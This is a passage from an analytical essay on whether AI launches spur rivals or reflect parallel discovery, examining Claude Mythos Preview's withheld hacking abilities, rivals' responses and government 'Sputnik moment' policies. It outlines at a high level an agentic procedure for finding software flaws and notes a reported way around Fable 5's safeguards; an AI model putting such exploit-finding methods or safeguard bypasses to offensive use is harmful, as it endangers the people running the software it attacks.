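An internal alarm such as a "code red" is also weaker evidence of a threat than it sounds. According to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*, Altman said on the day of the release that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared. OpenAI had previously called code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. Its research chief, Mark Chen, describes them in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) as a way to focus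 staff on one topic.

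## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability announced but withheld

Rivals could study GPT-3 through its detailed paper and ChatGPT by using it for free. They had much less to learn from when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic described the model as unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but published no training method and let only selected organisations use it. The following months are therefore the closest thing so far to a clean test of the demonstration effect.

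The access programme, Project Glasswing, had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and promised up to $100m in usage credits. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public.

### What Anthropic disclosed

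To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of it. Earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. In another test on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, the highest of five severity levels. Opus 4.6 had reached the third level once and never gone higher.

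Rivals had good reason to believe these results. Anthropic described several flaws that developers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, so other experts could check them. For some unfixed flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from its unpublished documents about them, so that it could later prove it had written the documents by April.

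The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles and was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

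Anthropic disclosed far less about how it made the model. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, runs to 244 pages, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The *System Card* describes the training in only a few paragraphs, which mention public web data, public and private datasets, text generated by other models and substantial further training after pretraining. Almost any frontier developer could give the same description. Anthropic also published a price, which was at best a rough clue to the model's size.

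The company was more open about how it used the model to look for flaws. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and started Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as coding agents. They essentially asked the model to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the most promising. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. A rival with a good enough model could probably have copied this procedure within days.

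### The claim that Anthropic didn't train for hacking

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

This is route information, and it may have been the most useful part of the announcement. A rival that had seen only the results might have suspected that they came from a secret collection of exploits, or from a large team of security experts writing training problems. Now it had a reason not to look for either, and to keep improving its general coding models and test them for hacking ability. It was already paying to develop those models, so following Anthropic would cost little extra.

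But the same claim is a reason to expect a small demonstration effect. If hacking ability comes with general progress, rivals making such progress will get it whether or not they hear about Mythos. The news would mainly prompt them to look for it sooner.

### OpenAI in April

OpenAI was not part of Project Glasswing. About a week after the announcement, Goldstein wrote in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that OpenAI was "reported to be about six months behind" in building a comparable model, but did not say who had reported it.

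On 14 April, a week after Mythos was announced, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted security professionals. Willison (2026) took it to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But most of what OpenAI offered predated the Mythos announcement. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the model as a version of GPT-5.4 with extra fine-tuning, which refused fewer legitimate security requests and could analyse compiled software. GPT-5.4 had come out on 5 March, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* (2026), and OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. A week is long enough for some fine-tuning, so Mythos could have prompted OpenAI to make the new variant, but it could equally have affected only when OpenAI announced it.

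OpenAI's post doesn't mention Mythos, but it argues against deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves, which reads like a criticism of Anthropic's decision to hand-pick its partners. OpenAI is also extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's launch may have had more influence on how widely OpenAI offered its models than on what it could build.

OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5, a new general model, before the end of April, at most 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic itself had first used an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 42 days before announcing it. OpenAI must therefore have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before the announcement, which makes this a strong case of parallel discovery.

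The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, later tested both. These scores come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 65.6% | 70.5% |
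| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 89.6% | 81.0% |

GPT-5.5's lead on the hacking puzzles is small enough to be chance, but Mythos Preview's lead on building exploits is too large for that. OpenAI was therefore a few weeks behind at most on the puzzles and further behind on exploits, which worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as a main reason for its limited release. The six-month estimate could still be right for that skill, but it was wrong for hacking ability in general.

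The scores are also relevant to Anthropic's claim about training. The two models scored almost the same at rewriting programs but very differently at building exploits, which is a little surprising if one skill simply follows from the other. But Mythos Preview was clearly better at fixing software, so general coding ability may explain part of the difference.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since "significantly outperformed this trend". Two companies that jump ahead of a trend in the same month are more likely to have been doing similar work for some time than to be reacting to each other.

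### Chinese companies from April to July

Two days after the announcement, a security laboratory at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, published *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026), which opens with Mythos and then presents Tencent's own automated system for finding flaws. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about.) Tencent could not have built the system in two days, so Mythos can have affected only how Tencent presented it.

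The security company Qihoo 360 had also started earlier. Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported in April that 360 had "in recent months" described an AI agent that had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws. The company had used the system at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, thought the system was significant but that it did not appear to match Mythos at reasoning. Microsoft credited researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding one of the flaws that 360 had claimed.

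In June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, argued that China needed its own Mythos. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him saying that such a weapon "must not be left solely in the hands of others". Zhou presented Tulongfeng, a flaw-finding model, as the "Chinese Mythos", along with a companion model for defence. According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*, he said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, and conceded that it was 20–30% less capable than US models.

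The 105 confirmations are only 3% of the total, but checking takes time, and developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of Anthropic's finds when Anthropic announced Mythos. The lack of independent tests is a bigger problem, because outsiders can't tell whether Tulongfeng was a new model or an improved version of the agent 360 already had. Zhou described it as a professional team, in contrast to a single "genius hacker", which sounds a lot like the "multi-agent" system from the spring.

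Evaluators have tested two general-purpose Chinese models from the same period. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 70 days after the Mythos announcement, and put its weights online. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had "rocked the internet" by matching the agentic abilities of models like Opus 4.8. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reported researchers' claims that the model could match the latest US models at finding security bugs.

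GLM-5.2 did less well in CAISI's tests. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score, and CAISI judged its overall hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February. The tests measured exploits and puzzles more than the search for unknown bugs, so the claim about bug-finding could still be true.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed AISI's simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts. If one success is enough, the follower lag is 100 days. But Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about the same as Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview's 22. It also failed to gain full control of its target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models did so in about 20. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed the network attack.

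### Sorting the responses

| Response | Date in 2026 | What the company had before 7 April | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's article | 9 April | The flaw-finding system itself | Existing work with new publicity |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | GPT-5.4 and the access programme | Adaptation of an existing model, perhaps hurried |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April | Most of the training | Parallel discovery |
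| Tulongfeng | June | An agent that found flaws | Existing project, expanded or renamed |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Earlier GLM models | Probably the next planned model |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Earlier Kimi models | Mostly planned work, with time for some response |

None of these is clearly a project that a company began because of Mythos. Tulongfeng comes closest, since Zhou used Mythos to justify it, but the company sells security software and would have given that justification no matter when it had started the project.

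Chinese models had begun to catch up on cyber tasks before any Chinese laboratory could have responded to Mythos Preview, so a demonstration effect cannot explain the start of their progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out at about the same time as Mythos Preview, was only 5 months behind on AISI's shorter tasks.

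This is weaker evidence against a demonstration effect than it may seem, because planning and training a new frontier model usually takes months. A laboratory that changed its research plans in April might have had nothing to show by July. The early responses can reveal new marketing, access rules and some fine-tuning, but little about decisions to train new models.

### What blurs the test

Rivals knew something about Mythos before the official announcement on 7 April, because the leaked documents about a tier above Opus had already appeared in Fortune. That was apparently on 27 March, since SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* dates the Fortune story to eleven days before the announcement. Counting from the leak adds eleven days to every lag, which still leaves too little time for OpenAI to have trained GPT-5.5 in response.

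On 31 March, Anthropic also accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, the program its researchers used to run Mythos Preview. The leak gave rivals a detailed look at software that helps a model work through a long task, but did not include the model's weights. Anyone who improved a hacking agent that spring could have learned from this code as well as from the announcement.

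Project Glasswing gave one major competitor access to Mythos Preview. Google, which develops its own frontier models, was a launch partner, though Anthropic limited partners to cybersecurity work. Google's later progress is therefore a poor guide to what a company can do from the announcement alone.

The period when most rivals had only the news to go on was also short. mythos.one, a website about the models, gives 9 June as the public release date of two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, nine weeks after the announcement and a week before GLM-5.2. The date is uncertain, because Axios reported on 23 June that the US government was still debating how to release them. According to mythos.one, Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, while some trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions. Once Fable 5 was public, rivals could study the general abilities of a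 model closely related to Mythos Preview, even if they couldn't easily get it to write exploits. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals who qualified for its verification programme.

### The case that withholding slows followers

Several Chinese commentators thought the launch would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up. Founder Park worried about losing the chance to distil leading models, as part of a broader argument that ChinaTalk translated. Founder Park called it an illusion that Chinese companies would soon catch up again, because that expectation came from a period when anyone could buy access to the best models.

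China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC made a similar point about security companies. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview to find flaws, improve their defences and share what they learned. Chinese companies lacked this access and had to rely on their own research, so IDC expected them to fall further behind, especially in finding unknown flaws.

The test results so far are compatible with this view. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came close to Opus 4.6, which their developers could have studied through its public service, but fell far short of Mythos Preview, which they could not study that way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. If Moonshot learned from public US models, it would have seen few exploits, because those models' safeguards block much of this work. But a laboratory five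 months behind would produce the same pattern without distillation.

A better check would be whether followers take longer to match Mythos Preview than they took to match earlier, public models. If the lag stays at the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured, a model with public weights would catch up between August and November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive had suggested 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3's July results came too early to answer this, and any later model's developers could also have learned from Fable 5.

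## When governments treat an AI result as a Sputnik moment

Governments also react to launches. While a company considers whether following a rival will be profitable, a government may fund a programme that will never make a profit, because it fears what another country could do with a lead. In the earlier investment example, a launch can raise the prize, V, without changing the chance of success, p, because officials now also value avoiding the harm of coming second.

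The term "Sputnik moment" refers to the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Such a moment starts with a foreign success that politicians and voters can understand without expert help. They conclude that their own country has fallen behind, which can be wrong even when the foreign success is real. People who want money, new institutions or new restrictions then find them much easier to get.

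### Sputnik and the missile gap

American engineers learned little about feasibility from Sputnik, since the United States had announced its own satellite plans in 1955. The shock was that the Soviets had launched a satellite first, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* says the US Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) four months after the launch, on 7 February 1958. The agency first worked on space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuel. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a historical study by Bird and Bird for the CIA, says the United States also started or sped up funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once.

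Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958, authorising about $1bn for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Sputnik explains why the act passed in 1958, but much less of what its supporters wanted. In the Senate Historical Office's interview *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible, recalled that the Senate had passed bills to fund schools for years, but the House had let them die. After Sputnik, he sent the committee's chairman a memo arguing that this was their chance. The staff collected proposals from scientific societies and had a bill by January. McClure invented "that God-awful title" because nobody could easily vote against defence. The bill's sponsor in the House had wanted federal scholarships since his election in 1948, according to WHYY's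 *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*.

The missile programmes were based on a worse mistake. In late 1957 the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960, and US Air Force intelligence forecast 500. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association. The United States had at least as many intercontinental missiles deployed as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed "missile gap".

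Thielmann blames much of the error on the public comparing analysts' estimates of how many missiles the Soviets *could* build with how many the United States *planned* to build. High estimates benefited the Air Force and John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged belief in the gap by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that official estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it.

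Spy planes and satellites eventually corrected the estimates. ARPA, which was created in response to the alarm, partly funded Corona, one of the satellite programmes that helped show the alarm had been exaggerated.

### Measures that followed AI results

| AI result | Government measure | Date | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats the best human Go players, 2016 and 2017 | China's New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | No single budget; a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030 | Faster development |
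| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | £100m to start | National capability at first, then safety |
| ChatGPT | Singapore's programme for a Southeast Asian language model | December 2023 | S$70m | Faster development |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | None | Export control |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | No new budget | Cyber defence and voluntary testing |
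| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | US export controls on both models | 12 June 2026 | None | Export control |

Each measure came after the result beside it, but the timing alone does not show that the result caused the measure. The evidence for causation varies a lot.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player, in May 2017. *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), from China's cabinet, the State Council, is dated 8 July, about six weeks after the second match, and was published on 20 July. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

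The most direct evidence of a link comes from two professors who had advised the Chinese government. They told the New York Times, which didn't name them, that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions, as Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* reported at the time. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later popularised the idea that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment.

But six weeks is very little time to write a national strategy that dozens of agencies have to agree on, so drafting had almost certainly begun before Ke Jie lost. The State Council had already included AI in its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, eight months before the first match, against Lee Sedol, and four agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. Chinese technology companies had been investing heavily in AI for longer than that, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

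*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explains the plan without mentioning AlphaGo. Creemers places the plan in a long tradition of central planning, in which the party identifies a basic problem and officials derive programmes from it. Triolo and Webster point to the science ministry, which was losing influence. The plan tied AI to nearly every other science programme and gave the ministry a new office to promote it.

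These explanations are compatible if the ministry, like McClure, already had a project it wanted when an event made others receptive to it. The 2016 match is the more likely influence because it left 16 months for drafting. AlphaGo may well have made the plan more ambitious, but it probably didn't prompt it.

The plan in turn alarmed Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to the plan's publication. The US Defense Department's AI budget request rose from about $800m for 2021 to $1.8bn for 2024, after defence companies and a national commission had warned about Chinese progress. Yet according to the plan itself, China lacked major original results in AI and lagged in chips, so Americans were reacting partly to what China hoped to build, as they had with the missile gap.

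### ChatGPT and national programmes

The British government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, with £100m of initial funding. It gave ChatGPT as an example of the technology and said it wanted "sovereign" capability in such models, so the link between the taskforce and ChatGPT is fairly strong. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had warned publicly about a race to build dangerously powerful AI. The taskforce's work shifted towards testing models built by others, and by November it had become the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI).

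Britain also promised about £900m for computing in March 2023, including a very large supercomputer. The government had commissioned the review of computing needs behind this promise in 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, so the funding was not a response to ChatGPT.

It is also hard to tell how far ChatGPT prompted state-backed language models elsewhere. Singapore's programme, announced a year after ChatGPT, was meant to produce a model that handles the region's languages and context better than Western ones. It could plausibly have been a reaction to ChatGPT's sudden popularity. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released its Falcon model in May 2023, but it had already built a large Arabic model, Noor, in 2022. ChatGPT may have brought Falcon more attention and money without having prompted the project.

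Transformer reports that ChatGPT made senior officials in the Biden administration more worried about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of companies' safety tests. The administration issued the first sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch, so they cannot have been a reaction to it.

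### DeepSeek-R1 and US policy

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $590bn in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that time. Investors feared that cheaper methods would reduce demand for chips, but cloud companies kept increasing their capital spending.

According to the policy journal American Affairs, policymakers and business commentators widely called DeepSeek's R1 a Sputnik moment and overstated the company's technical advances. R1 had matched o1 on a hard mathematics exam, but that didn't show that China had caught up in AI generally or that computing power no longer mattered.

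The US government's move to deregulate AI came too early to be a response to R1. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day R1 came out, and on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell, he signed an order to remove other barriers to American AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said R1 showed that "President Trump was right to rescind the Biden EO". Private companies announced the $500bn Stargate data-centre project at the White House on 21 January, so it must also have been in preparation before R1 came out.

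R1 is a more plausible cause of the April limit on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The leaders of the House committee on China asked for such a limit in January and cited DeepSeek. But Biden administration officials had already discussed restricting the chip, and in July 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales again. Supporters of export controls could cite R1 as evidence that China was close enough to be dangerous, while opponents could cite it as evidence that the controls had failed.

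### Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview came from an American company, Anthropic, so US officials had less reason to fund a programme to catch up and more reason to worry about who could use the model. They responded mainly with access rules.

The White House had resisted regulating AI largely because it feared losing the US lead over China, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation*. A news report republished by Sarkari Forms says that a briefing on the latest models' capabilities helped alarm Vice President JD Vance. He held a call with technology executives in April, and the administration began considering formal oversight. Trump then delayed the planned order, saying he didn't want to threaten the lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

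He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) doesn't mention Mythos, but it is mostly about the danger Anthropic had described. It directs agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing and provides no new money, though officials are to look for existing grants.

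Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations who saw the order as an attempt to stay deregulatory while confronting the risks of tools like Mythos Preview. Their view and the reported briefing are together better evidence of causation than the timing alone. Lobbying reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

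Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), this was the first time a government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Export controls had previously applied mostly to chips and other hardware. Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it switched off both models for everyone. That is why officials were still debating the models' release on 23 June, two weeks after Fable 5 came out.

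The immediate cause seems to have been narrower than the April announcement. Just Security notes that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and the government believed it knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on the market carried the same risk. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI, reportedly at the government's request, also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners.

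For Chinese officials, Mythos was closer to the original Sputnik, a foreign capability they could neither use nor inspect. ChinaTalk translated a warning from IDC's analysts that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws, but don't get early access to the fixes. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li Yan (2026) of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, argued that the model made technological independence more urgent for China.

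That is only an argument for spending, and the measures Chinese officials are known to have considered were mainly restrictions. In July, regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's best models, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). Trivium thought Beijing wanted the kind of control the US government was gaining over Mythos. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reported that by August officials were also drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies in case the United States acted first. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or API. Rivalry over chips and distillation would be enough to explain much of this without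 Mythos.

**Britain and the European Union.** The British government had created AISI after ChatGPT, so it could respond to Mythos Preview without a new law or budget. AISI tested the model within its existing programme. The EU had to negotiate for access, which Anthropic offered in early June after weeks of talks. American export controls blocked that access days later. Chatham House reports that the G7 countries then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models.

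### How controls can also speed up development

Anthropic used Mythos to argue for both more speed and more caution. Its paper *2028* (2026) calls the model a "wake-up call" and recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the same model in support of mandatory testing by outside experts. He also wants the government to be able to block a model that fails.

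The two proposals are consistent if a large lead gives companies time to be careful, as Anthropic argues. But restricting a rival's access can push it to develop its own technology faster. Li makes this argument about China, and the June export controls prompted similar arguments among American allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". If allied governments now fund their own models, export controls meant to contain one capability will have created more competitors.

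Anthropic answers that China's government was spending heavily on chips years before the export controls, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. This is a good argument about chips, where catching up requires factories and machines that few countries can build. It is weaker for models, since Chinese developers are only months behind.

### The dispute over the phrase

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She was criticising the wider talk of a race with China, but the criticism applies equally to calling each new model a Sputnik moment. In one of Transformer's examples, Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official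 concluded that it was a sales pitch. In another example, a 2024 campaign against a Californian safety bill, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. China's main AI strategy, AI+, is about using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI, although several Chinese companies say they are pursuing it. Chinese state media dislike the phrase "Sputnik moment". People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejects it for DeepSeek because it suggests Cold War confrontation. That position also suits the Chinese government, which opposes American chip controls.

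Anthropic responds to such critics in its paper. It accepts that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but maintains that the contest is real and that both governments describe it that way. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them wrong.

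The missile gap also gives some support to the critics' opponents. Bird and Bird call the early estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", since the Soviet Union was extremely secretive and the United States had little means of checking. A government in that position can't wait for certainty, but it can prefer measures that will be useful even if the alarm is false. Teaching more Americans mathematics and Russian was worthwhile with or without a missile gap, while much of the case for a dozen simultaneous weapons programmes depended on the gap being real.

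Governments can check some AI claims much faster than they could count missiles. US government evaluators could test the claims about GLM-5.2's hacking skills by running the model themselves. Chinese officials had no comparable way to test Mythos Preview, which may be one reason it worried them so much.

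## Telling a demonstration effect from parallel discovery

A rival that ships a similar model three months after a launch may have started work because of the launch, hurried to finish a model it was already building, or shipped on the day it had always planned. An outsider can't tell which from the three-month gap alone.

Chance can easily produce a short gap between one laboratory's success and the next. Suppose six laboratories work on the same capability without knowing of each other's work, and each is equally likely to finish at any time in a two-year period. The average gap between one finisher and the next is the length of the period divided by one more than the number of laboratories, or 24 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4 months. The second laboratory would look like a fast follower even though it worked independently.

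### Multiple discovery

Sociologists have studied multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same discovery. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Robert Merton had found more than 260 examples by 1961, as (Roughly) Daily recounts. Merton (1963) noted that historians, lawyers, engineers and others had been pointing out the pattern for a century and a half.

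Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, only discoveries made by a single person need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century scientist who left many discoveries unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing about his success, so they can't have been reacting to it.

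Even if Merton was right that somebody else would have made the discovery eventually, a demonstration could still matter a great deal by helping them make it months earlier.

The old lists of parallel discoveries also include demonstration effects. Ogburn and Thomas listed the telescope, with Galileo among its inventors. But Galileo built his telescope in 1609 after hearing that a Dutchman had made a device that made distant things look close. He had to work out the details himself, but he knew that such a device was possible.

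A long list of examples doesn't show how common multiple discovery is, either. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* catalogues attempts to measure the rate, including one based on patent lawsuits. Christopher Cotropia and Mark Lemley (2009) found that about 11% of a sample of American patent complaints accused the defendant of copying, which suggests most companies sued over a patent had developed the technology themselves. But a patent owner can win without proving copying, so some owners may not bother to allege it. A defendant that copied nothing may also have begun work after hearing of a competitor's success, and the lawsuits don't show how often that happens.

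### What the available tests can show

The most direct test is whether the rival's project began before the launch. A launch can't have caused a project that was already under way, though it can still change the budget or the deadline, as Geoffrey Irving's account of GPT-3 and DeepMind suggests. But research projects rarely have a clear starting date. A company may publish a relevant paper, drop the idea for two years and revive it just after a competitor's launch. The old paper shows that the company could do the work, but not that the project was active when the competitor launched.

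Comparing the follower lag with the time needed to build such a system can give a firmer answer. If a model takes at least six months to build and a rival ships one after two months, the rival must have done at least four months of work before the launch. This is the main reason to think OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not a response to Claude Mythos Preview. However, the test applies only to building the model. Anthropic had trained Claude well before ChatGPT came out, but ChatGPT probably still brought forward Claude's release.

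The test is much weaker for reasoning models, because a developer can make one quickly from a model it already has. DeepSeek pretrained V3, the model underneath R1, in less than two months. The reinforcement learning that produced its large AIME gains took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 chips. A laboratory with a good pretrained model could have done this several times in the three months after o1's launch, although knowing what to do was harder than running the training.

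Forecasts can help show whether a launch revealed anything new about what was feasible. If everybody expected the result, rivals had little to learn from it. But outsiders can be surprised by something that rivals saw coming. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Two laboratories then reached the gold-medal standard at the same olympiad.

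A sudden change in a rival's hiring, computing budget or publications at the time of a launch would also be good evidence of a demonstration effect, if the trend had been steady beforehand. Krieger made a similar check in the study of drug trials. But AI companies rarely disclose how they divide computing power between projects, and their papers often appear months after the decisions behind them.

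Rivals may also react to a model before its launch. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, and in July 2024 that it was working on reasoning under the name Strawberry. A rival that reacted to those reports would have started before o1 came out, and an outsider could easily mistake its work for parallel discovery.

Ideally, researchers would compare companies that heard about a launch with similar companies that didn't, but this is nearly impossible because everyone in the industry hears about a public launch within hours. They can instead compare companies that had different amounts to learn from it. If a launch speeds up the laboratories that had doubted an approach but not those already pursuing it, cheaper chips are an unlikely explanation, because they should have helped both groups.

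### The followers of o1

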